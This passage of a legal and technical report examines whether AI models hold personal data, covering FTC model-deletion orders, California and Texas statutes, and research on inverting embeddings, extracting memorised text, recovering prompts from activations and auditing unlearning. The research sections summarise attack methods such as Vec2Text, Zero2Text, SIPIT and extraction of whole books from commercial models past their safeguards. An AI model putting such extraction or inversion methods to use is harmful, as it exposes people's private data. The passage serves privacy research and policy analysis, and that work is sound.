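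A separate provision would add an exception to Article 9 for confirming a person's identity when the biometric data, or the means needed for the check, are under that person's sole control. It would cover, for example, an office door that compares a worker's face with a template on the worker's own badge. The Board and the EDPS were more favourable to this provision. It would not help Clearview, whose subjects control neither the data nor the means of checking it, or World, because the Orb's check searches among everyone enrolled and other organisations hold the shares.

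Two further provisions deal with training AI. The first would state that developers may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for building and running AI systems, which the Board already accepted in some cases in its Opinion 28/2024. People would have an unconditional right to object. The second would allow sensitive data that ends up in a training set despite efforts to exclude it, provided the developer removes what it finds or, where that would take disproportionate effort, keeps it out of the system's outputs. Supporters say web-scale training is impossible without such a rule, because nobody can check billions of pages for mentions of somebody's illness. Opponents think it rewards developers for collecting data first and checking it later.

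Neither provision would obviously help a company like Clearview. The legitimate interests test would still require weighing the company's interest against people's rights, and Clearview failed that test in France. The tolerance for sensitive data covers data that gets in by accident, but Clearview computes its vectors deliberately.

The proposed change to the definition has lost support because, as White reported, the member states want to keep the existing wording. Negotiations with the European Parliament are still to come. If the existing definition stays, the courts will decide World's case on the reasoning in EDPS v SRB, including the indirect rule that the Commission's text would have weakened.

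## Everalbum and the rules that reach the trained model

The European orders against Clearview dealt with data it had stored about people, but photographs of faces also leave traces in the weights of any network trained on them. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete its users' face embeddings and the models it had trained on their pictures. California and Texas have since passed statutes that mention AI models or systems, and each statute uses a different test.

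### What the photo app did

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored people's photos and videos on the company's servers. About 12 million people had installed it, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. In February 2017 the company added a feature called Friends, which grouped a user's pictures by face and let the user name each group. Everalbum turned the feature on for all users and gave them no way to turn it off.

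From May 2018, users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union saw a pop-up asking whether they wanted Ever to use face recognition to make albums of them and their friends. Everyone else got the same choice in April 2019. Of the roughly 300,000 people who answered, about a quarter said no. From July 2018, a help page told users that by turning on face recognition they were giving the company permission to use it, but most of them could not yet turn it on or off.

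Meanwhile, Everalbum used the pictures to build its own face recognition network. It compiled four training sets, each combining faces cropped from users' photos with faces from public datasets.

| Training set | Users whose pictures it left out | What happened to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2017 | None by location | Discarded after testing |
| April 2018 | Those in the US and the EU | Discarded after testing |
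| June 2018 | Those in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU | Entered in a US government accuracy test |
| August 2019 | Those who had not turned face recognition on | Used in the app and sold to businesses under the name Paravision |

The complaint charged Everalbum with deceiving users through its help page and through a promise to delete their photos when they closed their accounts. About 36,000 people had closed their accounts, and the company kept their photos until at least October 2019. The FTC did not charge that training a network on users' photos was itself illegal.

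### What the order covers

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* defines a "face embedding" as data, such as a list of numbers, "derived in whole or in part from an image of an individual's face". The data need not identify anybody or describe the geometry of the face. Facial landmarks from a virtual try-on tool would qualify, and a PhotoDNA hash of a selfie probably would too. When the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, worried that the definition missed embeddings that give a range of probable values instead of a single point, the FTC (2021) replied that the definition already included them.

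Read literally, the definition covers the network's weights, since they are numbers derived partly from pictures of faces. The order doesn't depend on that reading, because it separately covers any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users. It counts ordinary photographs as biometric information.

Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the models it had trained on users' pictures and the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to them. It could keep the embedding of a user who consented in time, but it had to delete the models even if users consented. Before training another model on users' pictures, Everalbum had to tell them, separately from its privacy policy, every purpose for which it would use the pictures, and get their express consent.

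### Why the Commission wanted the models gone

Chopra (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, wrote that the order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception". He contrasted it with the FTC's 2019 settlements with Google and Facebook, which let both companies keep technology improved with improperly obtained data. Lawyers call the forced deletion of algorithms built with such data algorithmic disgorgement. According to Mintz (2024), a law firm, the FTC first ordered it in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. Mintz also quotes another commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, as saying that a company shouldn't profit from illegally collected data or from an algorithm built with it.

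This reasoning does not require a finding that the network contains anyone's face. If two companies ended up with identical weights, but one had trained on photos it was entitled to use and the other on photos it got by deception, only the second would have to delete its model. The regulator therefore avoids the hard problem of working out what each picture contributed to the weights. Each picture changes the weights slightly, and the effect of each change depends on the earlier ones, so nobody can simply subtract Ana's contribution (researchers are working on "unlearning" methods that approximate this). The FTC needed to know only which pictures went into training, and Everalbum had records of that.

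One complaint is that the penalty may bear little relation to the harm. *Facial Recognition Tech and Biometrics Under Scrutiny at FTC*, an article from the law firm Wiley, points out that the FTC never alleged any misuse of the technology, and that losing the technology may hurt a company more than a fine.

The complaint's dates strengthen that objection. The misleading help page appeared in July 2018, a month after Everalbum compiled its third training set. The fourth set used only pictures from people who had turned face recognition on. All four sets left out closed accounts, so they did not include the photos Everalbum wrongly kept. It is therefore hard to trace any of the four networks to either deception the FTC charged. Chopra described the order as covering technology enhanced by "improperly obtained photos", but its wording covers everything trained on Ever photos, properly obtained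 or not.

There are also arguments for deleting the models. The people who clicked "yes" had agreed to albums of their friends, and the pop-up didn't mention a product for security companies. The FTC also had no power to fine a first offender under the law it was enforcing, as it told the World Privacy Forum. If Everalbum hadn't had to delete the models, it would have lost some photos and embeddings and promised to behave better, but kept the part of the business that made money from the pictures. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court had to decide how closely a model must be linked to the wrongdoing to justify deleting it.

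It is unclear how much the order cost the company. JD Supra reports that Paravision said its most recent model used no data from Ever's users. If so, it could keep selling face recognition. A face network is fairly cheap to retrain, but a large language model can cost many millions of dollars to train, and under the words "in whole or in part" a single improperly obtained file would be enough to require its deletion. A rule that considered how much the bad data contributed would be fairer but much harder to apply.

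### Later orders, and a change of direction

In December 2023 the FTC used the remedy against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had run face recognition in its stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC objected to how the company had used the technology. Mintz describes the case as the first in which the FTC applied its power over unfair practices to an allegedly discriminatory use of AI. The FTC's *Decision and Order* banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years and required it to delete the pictures connected with the system and "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Unlike Everalbum, which had to deal only with its own copies, Rite Aid also had to find everyone else who had received the material, apart from government bodies, tell them to delete it and demand written confirmation.

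The FTC also applied the remedy to data other than faces. In early 2024 it proposed that Outlogic, which sold phone location data, destroy models built from data it could not show consent for, according to Covington's *FTC Announces Proposed Consent Orders Related to Location Data* (2024). That December, two more location data businesses, Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, agreed to delete all their "data products", according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert.

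The deletion remedy has become much rarer since the change of administration in January 2025, at least in the settlements that have drawn attention. Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that on 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador called the deletion of data and algorithms "more extreme measures", but said all options were still on the table. Neither a settlement with Disney over children's data nor one with the dating site OkCupid, which the FTC announced the day Meador spoke, contained a deletion term.

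The OkCupid case resembles Everalbum's. The FTC alleged that in 2014 OkCupid gave nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company in which its founders had invested, contrary to its own privacy policy. Clarifai trained face recognition models on them. The settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting what they do with data, and Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that it lacks even the privacy programme that many earlier orders required. Clarifai was not a defendant, but it certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos, and nine days later told a member of Congress, Lori Trahan, that it had deleted the models too, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Trahan replied that the FTC should never have settled for less. An order like Rite Aid's would have obliged OkCupid to demand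 that Clarifai delete the photos and models. The models were deleted twelve years after Clarifai received the photos, and nobody has said how long they were in use or whether other companies hold copies.

In May 2026 the FTC filed a proposed settlement with Kochava, which also deals in location data. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires Kochava to remove the links to individuals from its old location data or make the data non-sensitive. Unlike Outlogic's order two years earlier, it has no term on models built from that data.

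The White House has pushed in the same direction. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change or cancel those that "unduly burden AI innovation". *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the first prominent result. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an order that had stopped the company Rytr from offering an AI tool for writing customer reviews, reasoning that the tool was not illegal just because people could misuse it. Rytr's order did not involve deleting models, and the reasoning doesn't readily apply to Everalbum's order, which rested on the company's own alleged deception. In any case, reopening old deletion orders would achieve little for companies that have already complied.

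### California and what a system can output

California's AB 1008 amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law, which gives people rights to see, correct and delete the information businesses hold about them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. The bill lists formats in which personal information can exist, including paper, video tape, compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

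An earlier draft listed "the model weights of artificial neural networks" instead, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The change matters because a system includes more than its weights. If a chatbot searches the web and gives a user Dora's phone number from an old club newsletter, the system has output personal information even though its weights contain none. Suppose another company's chatbot memorised the number in training, and the company adds a filter that blocks phone numbers. The system can arguably no longer output the number, but the number is still in the weights, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the filter.

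The wording fits face recognition even more awkwardly. Given Ana's photograph, a face network outputs her embedding, which is information about her. But that information came from the photograph, and the network would also output an embedding for a person born after its training ended. On a literal reading, AB 1008 covers nearly every face network, regardless of whose faces were in the training set.

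Before Newsom signed the bill, a coalition of opponents made a related objection in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024). They called the wording "inaccurate and misleading" and complained that the bill never defined "AI systems". A compressed file always returns the same contents, while a model's answer depends on the question and on chance, and may be invented. In *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, Francis, Do and Gray also found the wording ambiguous.

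The best reply to the critics is that the clause does less than they feared. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024), which helps enforce the Act, described a version of the bill as underscoring that personal information, as already defined, can take these forms. So a model is not personal information merely because it is on the list. But a company can no longer argue that Dora's number stops being her information once it is dispersed through a few billion weights. That seems right, because Dora's problem is that strangers can get the number, however the company stores it. Under this reading, somebody has to test what the system will output, and failing to extract the number doesn't prove that nobody else could.

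### Texas and what a system is for

Only the state attorney general can enforce Texas's biometric statute, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle a suit under it over Tag Suggestions. *H.B. No. 149*, passed in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, exempts from the statute the training, processing and storage of biometric identifiers involved in developing or offering AI models. The exemption does not apply if a system is used or deployed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific ...".

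A related bill, as introduced (Texas Legislature, 2025), would have exempted AI training "unless performed for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". The difference between this wording and the enacted text probably determines how the law treats every face recognition developer. A company training a network to tell people apart would have had trouble claiming the exemption in the related bill. Under the enacted text, it can train the network without notice or consent, and those requirements become an issue only when a system goes into use.

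The enacted text also doesn't specify whose use counts. If a university publishes a face network and a shop uses it to recognise customers, the shop has plainly deployed a system to identify people. It is unclear whether the university would then lose its exemption for the training pictures, even though it has done nothing new. The sensible reading is that each party is responsible only for its own conduct, but the text doesn't make this explicit.

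A rule about how a model is used comes too late for the people in its training pictures. Ana's face may help train a network that a company later uses to identify Ben. Nobody had to tell Ana about the training, and by the time Ben is identified she has no practical way to learn that her picture was involved. Supporters can answer that most of the harm of face recognition comes from identifying people, that many models trained on faces never do this, and that whoever deploys the system is usually the only one who can ask for consent. This answers the concern about Ben but does very little for Ana. The Act does help her on one point. According to a Texas Legislature analysis of the bill, a company can't infer her consent just because her picture is online, unless she put it there herself.

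Even Ben's protection has a large gap, because a further exemption covers AI systems developed or deployed to prevent security incidents, fraud and other illegal activity. That would probably include a shoplifter detector like Rite Aid's. The Security Industry Association welcomed the changes in *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025), but told developers that the duties of notice, consent and destruction can return if they later put a trained system to another use.

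Illinois's BIPA has no comparable provision, even after the August 2024 amendment. An Illinois plaintiff who objects to the training of a network has to rely on the templates or reference vectors that the developer computed in the process, and show that the developer collected or possessed them.

### One model, three answers

Whether a model is covered depends on its origin under the FTC's orders, its output under AB 1008, and its use under the Texas exemption. Here is how four models would fare if each rule applied to all of them.

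| Model | Origin | Output | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision's 2019 face network | Covered, as the order shows | Arguably covered, since it outputs embeddings | Covered when somebody identifies people with it |
| Face-blurring tool trained on photos obtained by deception | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Chatbot trained on lawfully obtained text that recites Dora's number | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
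| Face network trained on paid volunteers, used to find protesters | Not covered | Arguably covered | Covered |

The blurring tool is the hardest case for a rule based on where the training data came from, because deleting the tool protects nobody's face and may expose a few. But if the company could keep it, the company would have a reason to deceive its next users too. The face network trained on volunteers poses the opposite problem. Its developer treated everyone in the training set properly, but the people it threatens were never in that set, so investigating where the pictures came from would not help them.

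A regulator can apply the origin rule using a company's records and the use rule by observing what the company's customers do, without examining the model. The output rule requires evidence about the model itself. For the chatbot, that means finding out whether Dora's number is in the weights or came from somewhere else.

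## What embeddings, weights and activations encode about a person

A chatbot that gives a stranger Dora's phone number from the club newsletter may have found the number through a search database, which stores an embedding of each passage, or memorised it in its weights. In both cases, the number also affects the model's activations while it writes the answer. Experiments on the three kinds of representation give different results, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the other two.

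### Getting text back from an embedding

A text embedding is typically a list of around 1,000 numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A search tool embeds the user's question and looks for the stored passages with the closest embeddings. Some companies send a hosting service only the embeddings and keep the text to themselves, on the assumption that nobody can recover the text from the numbers.

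Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. They first trained a second network to reconstruct inputs from embeddings, as researchers had done with face templates. It almost never got a passage of 32 tokens exactly right (a token is a word or part of one). They then added a correction loop and called the method Vec2Text. The attacker embeds the first guess, and another network uses the difference between that embedding and the stolen one to revise the guess. If the stolen embedding came from "Dora's new number is 555 0142", the first guess might be "Dora has a new phone", and each round should bring the wording closer. The attacker needs to be able to send text to the embedding model but doesn't need access to its internals.

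Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from the embeddings of GTR-base, an openly available model, after 50 rounds that each kept several candidate texts. From an OpenAI model's embeddings, it recovered 61% of 32-token web passages, but only 8% when the passages averaged 81 tokens. An embedding has the same number of entries however long the text is, so it has less room for each word of a longer text.

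Morris and colleagues embedded short extracts from hospital notes in which other researchers had replaced the patients' real names with invented ones. The attack recovered 89% of the full names, but only 26% of the extracts word for word. Because the names were invented, the attack could only have obtained them from the embeddings.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the experiments and got 94% where the original had 92%, but found that an inverter does much worse on passages of a length it wasn't trained for. They also tested the attack on passwords from a 2015 leak. It recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from the OpenAI model's embeddings. Passwords have little meaning, so these embeddings must store some of the spelling as well as the gist.

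In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes applied the same attack to newer commercial models in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They used short texts of 60 to 80 characters and a much smaller search, with at most five rounds and one candidate text.

| Study | Embedding model | Texts | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | Wikipedia, 32 tokens | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI ada-002 | Web pages, about 81 tokens | 8% |
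| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Questions and requests about health | 47.4% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | General requests | 24.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral mistral-embed | Questions and requests about health | 31.6% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | Questions and requests about health | 14.8% |

The recovery rate for GTR-base embeddings was 92% in one test but 14.8% in a later one, which searched less and used texts unlike those the inverter had trained on. A low recovery rate quoted by a company may therefore reflect how much effort went into the attack. The high figure for health may also be partly an artefact, because many of those texts follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", and they are prompts typed by users, not medical records.

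### Embeddings from an unknown model

Vec2Text needs access to the model that made the embeddings. Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, in which a language model proposes candidate sentences and the attacker scores them against the stolen embedding. It requires no training and no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings, but the attacker must still query the victim's embedding model.

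*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for paired examples too. Researchers who fitted a map between two face networks needed photographs that had gone through both. Here the attacker has a stolen database of text embeddings from an unknown model and any other embedding model of their own. Two networks learn to translate between the two sets of embeddings, and the training rewards translations that look like genuine embeddings, preserve the distances between texts, and return to the starting point when translated back. A single stolen embedding would not be enough, because the method relies on how a large set of embeddings is arranged, and different models produce similar enough arrangements to align.

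For most pairs of models, more than 90% of translated embeddings were closer to the right target than to any of about 8,000 others. But the attacker needs many stolen embeddings. In one test, the rate was 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. The translation also worked much less well on medical records. When the two models had unrelated designs, the right target there was the closest match between 1% and 60% of the time.

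Jha and colleagues then ran an inversion method on the translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. For the best pair of models, the output revealed something about 80% of the emails, according to another language model acting as judge, though this is a much lower bar than exact recovery. For example, the method turned an email to John about "the following trades" into a sentence about future transactions that "may await John G". Someone who stole the embeddings would learn who was writing about what, but probably not exact details such as a phone number.

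Morris and colleagues proposed adding a little random noise to each embedding. At the right noise level, search quality fell by about 2%, while the score for reconstructed text fell to 13% of what it had been. Seputis and colleagues got a similar benefit from rounding each number to 8 bits, which cut the score from 59 to 19 on one collection without affecting search. On a collection of short questions, the score fell only from 36 to 27. Both studies were weak tests because the inverters had trained on clean embeddings, and a real attacker would adapt. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes such an attack, which trains a network to remove the noise and then fine-tunes the inverter on noisy embeddings.

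### How researchers measure memorisation

An embedding comes from one text, but a model's weights come from billions. Most of what the weights store is therefore general, except for passages the model has memorised. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early attacks limited to sending prompts to a model extracted hundreds of training passages word for word, some of them rare and sensitive.

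The usual test splits a passage from the training data in two, gives the model the first part, and checks whether it continues with the second. Language models usually choose each token at random according to probabilities, so a single try can miss. A better measure is the probability of the whole continuation, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated on the assumption that the model has produced the earlier ones:

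p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Given the prompt "Ana was born on", a model could continue with "14 March 1962", which it splits into the four tokens 14, March, 19 and 62. If it gives each token a probability of 0.9, it produces the whole date with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66% of the time. If it always picks the most likely token, it produces the date every time.

The 66% is informative only when compared with the probability of guessing the date. A model that had learned how dates are written but nothing about Ana might give the day a probability of 1 in 31, the month 1 in 12, the "19" 0.9 and the last two digits 1 in 100. The product is about 1 in 41,000, so 66% would be strong evidence that the weights hold her birthday. But if the prompt began "Ana turned 60 on 14 March 2022", any competent model could calculate the date from the prompt, and 66% would be weak evidence that the weights hold it.

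Memorization is easier to distinguish from chance in long passages, because the probability of producing a passage by chance falls quickly with length. Even if a model gives each token a probability of 0.9, the probability of producing all 50 tokens of a passage is only 0.5%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a 50-token continuation as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. To check that threshold, they tested books published after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, every continuation had a probability below a trillionth of the threshold.

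They then tested 14 models on 200 books. For three of the models and two novels, the table shows how much of each novel the model would reproduce, in 50-token passages, at least half the time when given the preceding 50 tokens. All three models were trained on both novels.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 43.26% | 0.12% |
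| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | 4.40% | 0.10% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 0.08% | 0.26% |

On average, the Llama 3.1 model had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from the collection of pirated books used in the tests. Yet Cooper and colleagues got it to write out nearly all of *Harry Potter* from the first few words. An average is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has memorised from any one book, and presumably about any one person.

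Companies that offer their models only as a service usually add safeguards against extracting training text, but these don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested fourteen books on four commercial models and reports getting two whole books, nearly word for word, out of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### What models memorise about people

How often a personal detail appears in the training data doesn't reliably predict whether a model will memorise it, although repetition is the best-known cause of memorisation and removing duplicates reduces it considerably. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studied models trained further on specialised sets of documents. In one set, personal details in the document headers were among the most frequent items, yet the models memorised them only when each training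 step changed the weights about ten times as much.

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found that larger models generally carried more risk of reproducing a book's text. It also found passages that a model had practically no chance of copying exactly but an 86% chance of copying with up to five small changes. Such a near-copy of a novel is almost as good as the original, but changing one digit of Dora's phone number makes it someone else's.

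Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, tested 15 models on facts about named people, 100 well known and 100 lesser known. The facts, such as occupation and place of birth, came from Wikidata, a public database. The test checked whether a model assigned the true answer a higher probability than 100 false ones. The score corrects for what the model would predict about people in general and about people with similar names, since a French-sounding name makes French citizenship an easy guess.

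A fact counted as memorised only if the true answer came first in all eleven phrasings of the sentence. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights had memorised 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. The version with 70 billion weights had memorised only 18.7% for the lesser-known group, though larger models tended to have higher confidence in the facts they had memorised. If one phrasing out of eleven was enough, the figure for well-known people rose above 80%. Some of that rise is luck, because a model guessing at random among 101 answers has about a 10% chance of being right at least once in eleven independent tries. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so models have probably memorised less about people like Dora than about any group Staufer tested.

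Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that language models that reproduce private details in tests are mostly using clues in the prompt. They collected email addresses and phone numbers from public training data in 32 languages and gave three models the 100 tokens that came before each one. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. On average, the successful prompts already contained a string matching 90% of the email address, compared with 50% for the unsuccessful ones. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When they counted only prompts without such clues, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

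This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated the problem, but it comes from fairly small models, and Cooper and colleagues' results show that a large model can hold much more. Whether a model stores a detail or infers it also matters less to the person than to the researcher. If a chatbot works out Dora's email address from her name and her employer's usual format, a stranger has her address even though the weights don't contain it.

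Image generators memorise training images too. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the standard attack on Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. The attackers picked captions whose images appeared many times in the training data and generated 500 pictures from each, according to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey. Images that were repeated more often were copied more often. Generators that work from captions also copy far more often than those that don't. A press photograph on hundreds of websites, always captioned with the subject's name, is therefore at much greater risk of being copied than a holiday snapshot posted once.

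### Reading activations

For each token it processes, a language model computes a list of often thousands of numbers, called activations, at every layer. The simplest tool for reading them is a linear probe. Researchers collect activations from many prompts for which they know some fact, such as whether the person mentioned is a doctor. They fit one weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for doctors and low for everyone else. If the activations are (2, 1, −3) and the weights are (0, 0, −1), the sum is 3 and the probe classifies the person as a doctor.

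A probe finds only what it was trained to detect, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. Like the second network that *SCOUT* uses on face templates, it converts each list of numbers into a much longer one with only a few active entries, called features, and learns to reconstruct the original from them. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature. *Position* (2025) calls a feature interpretable if its value tracks the presence or absence of a single concept. Features are useful for finding properties nobody thought to look for, but *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which they did not consistently beat simple probes at detecting a known property.

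Some features correspond to individual people. In 2024 Anthropic researchers reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet for famous figures, including the physicist Richard Feynman. Other features track whether the model recognises a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found some that switch on almost only for names the model recognises and others that switch on almost only for names it doesn't. Turning up a feature for recognised names while asking about an athlete who doesn't exist made the model more likely to make up an answer.

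Someone with the weights could use such a feature to check quickly whether a model recognises Dora's name. The check would be rough, because she may share her name with a famous person, and it would not reveal what the model knows about her. If a probe correctly predicts Dora's profession when the prompt contains only her name, the model has either memorised her profession or guessed it from the name. If the prompt mentions her profession, the probe is only recovering what the prompt supplied.

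### Recovering the whole prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard language model almost certainly gives every prompt different activations. Two prompts can share the same final activations only if the model's weights fall in a set so small that random starting values have zero probability of landing in it and ordinary training never moves the model into it. The team also compared billions of pairs of prompts on six models and found no two with the same activations.

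The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt exactly from a language model's activations. The model reads from left to right, so the activations at the first position depend only on the first token. The attacker tries tokens until one produces the stolen activations at that position, keeps it, and repeats this for each later position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that takes at most a million trials, while trying every possible 20-token prompt would take about 10^94.

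The attack requires the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. Those activations could leak from the cache a provider keeps during a conversation to avoid recomputing them. In principle, the activations at the last position alone determine the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering it from them to future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that the proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers round them. Heavy rounding could make two prompts indistinguishable.

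The theorem alone does not make the text easy to recover. A good hash function also gives different passwords different codes, in practice, and nobody can read a password off its hash. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up on the small model GPT-2, makes the related point that there is exactly one right answer and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. SIPIT is more worrying because it computes that answer. For anybody who has the weights, a complete set of saved activations is nearly equivalent to a saved copy of the conversation.

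### Present, readable and used

People often conflate three claims about a representation. The first is that the information is present, which the theorem establishes for prompts. The second is that some decoder can extract it, which a probe or an inverter demonstrates. The third is that the model uses it to produce its answer. Showing this requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

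In the probe example, the probe identified the person as a doctor from the third number, −3. If the rest of the model used only the first two numbers, setting the third to zero would make the probe fail without changing the chatbot's answer. A company could then truthfully say that its model doesn't use people's professions, even though anyone with the activations could read the professions from them.

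Experiments have found various gaps of this kind. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) disturbed a model's activations at one of several places and asked the model where. A probe could recover the location even when the model answered wrongly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that detects true and false statements in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and compared the features the probe relied on with those that most affected the model's answers. The two sets overlapped by about 12%. Switching off the shared features reversed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

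*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the opposite mismatch in the middle layers of a model that counts objects in pictures, where activations strongly affected the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count easily, but changing the activations had little effect on the answer. So whether a probe can read somebody's ethnicity from a model's activations doesn't prove whether the model uses it. But a thief who steals the activations could learn the ethnicity from a successful probe even if the model doesn't use it.

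### Unlearning

If a model has memorised Dora's number, the surest remedy is to retrain it without the newsletter. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the energy costs alone of training a large model at up to several million dollars, so developers will not retrain a model for each person who asks. They can instead add a filter, which leaves the weights unchanged, or use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the weights to make the unwanted output unlikely while trying to preserve the model's other behaviour.

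Tests of unlearning usually find that some information about the removed data remains in the model. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compared language models' activations before and after unlearning and found that a linear readout could still extract information about the supposedly forgotten data. Unlearning had changed the models' outputs far more than it had changed what someone with access to the weights could extract. Models that retained more of this information tended to be more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct such data.

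*The Unseen Threat* (2026) found traces of forgotten pictures in small image classifiers by changing the pictures too slightly for a person to notice. After unlearning, the classifiers still recognised about 11% of the pictures in one test and more than 8% in another. Removing one person's data can also harm somebody else. The survey *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) notes that a record that was safe from detection may become detectable once others are removed.

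Verifying that one person's data is gone is harder still. A search engine can delete the link to a page, but Staufer points out that a language model has no such entry for each person. Somebody has to list the facts to remove, a step that existing methods assume is already done, and then test for those facts in every phrasing that might bring them out. If each prompt has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing Dora's number, the company could send the chatbot 1,000 prompts and still have a 37% chance of never seeing it.

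A company with the weights can do better by calculating the number's probability directly, as Cooper and colleagues do for books, but only for the prompts it thinks of. It needs the number to do this, so it must either keep a copy of what it promised to delete or ask Dora for it again. It also needs to know how low the probability should be. The natural standard is the probability in a model that never saw the newsletter, which the company would have to train.

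A fact about one person can also be a fact about someone else. If a company makes its model unlearn "Dora is married to Ben", the model may stop producing that sentence when asked about Dora but still name her when asked who Ben's wife is. Removing that answer too means changing the information the model holds about Ben, who may not have asked for any change.

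## Is a language model personal data? Hamburg, the European Data Protection Board and the courts

A company has to remove Dora's number from its model only if European law treats the model as personal data. If the weights hold no personal data, she can ask the company to stop its chatbot from giving out the number, but she has no right to have the weights changed. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took the view that language models hold no personal data. Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a test under which many models do.

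### Hamburg's argument from tokens

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg authority (HmbBfDI) separated the model from the chatbot built around it, and its claim concerned only the model's weights. It accepted that a chatbot's answers can contain personal data and that the GDPR covers training on such data.

The authority's argument starts with tokens, the fragments into which software cuts all text before training. They come from a fixed list of several tens of thousands. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" (Mia Müller has lied) becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. No fragment refers to a person, and "ogen" also ends "personenbezogen", the German word for "personal" in "personal data". Training then adjusts the weights so that likely continuations get higher probabilities. In some contexts "Mü" is followed more often by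 "ller" than by "he", which would complete the word "Mühe" (effort). The authority regarded this as a fact about the German language, not about a woman named Mia Müller.

The Hamburg authority then considered the words "relating to" in the definition of personal data. The EU Court of Justice has found that IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers can relate to a person, because each points to a particular individual or to something that individual owns. In the authority's view, tokens and weights have no such targeted link, so it doesn't matter whether anybody has the means to identify the person.

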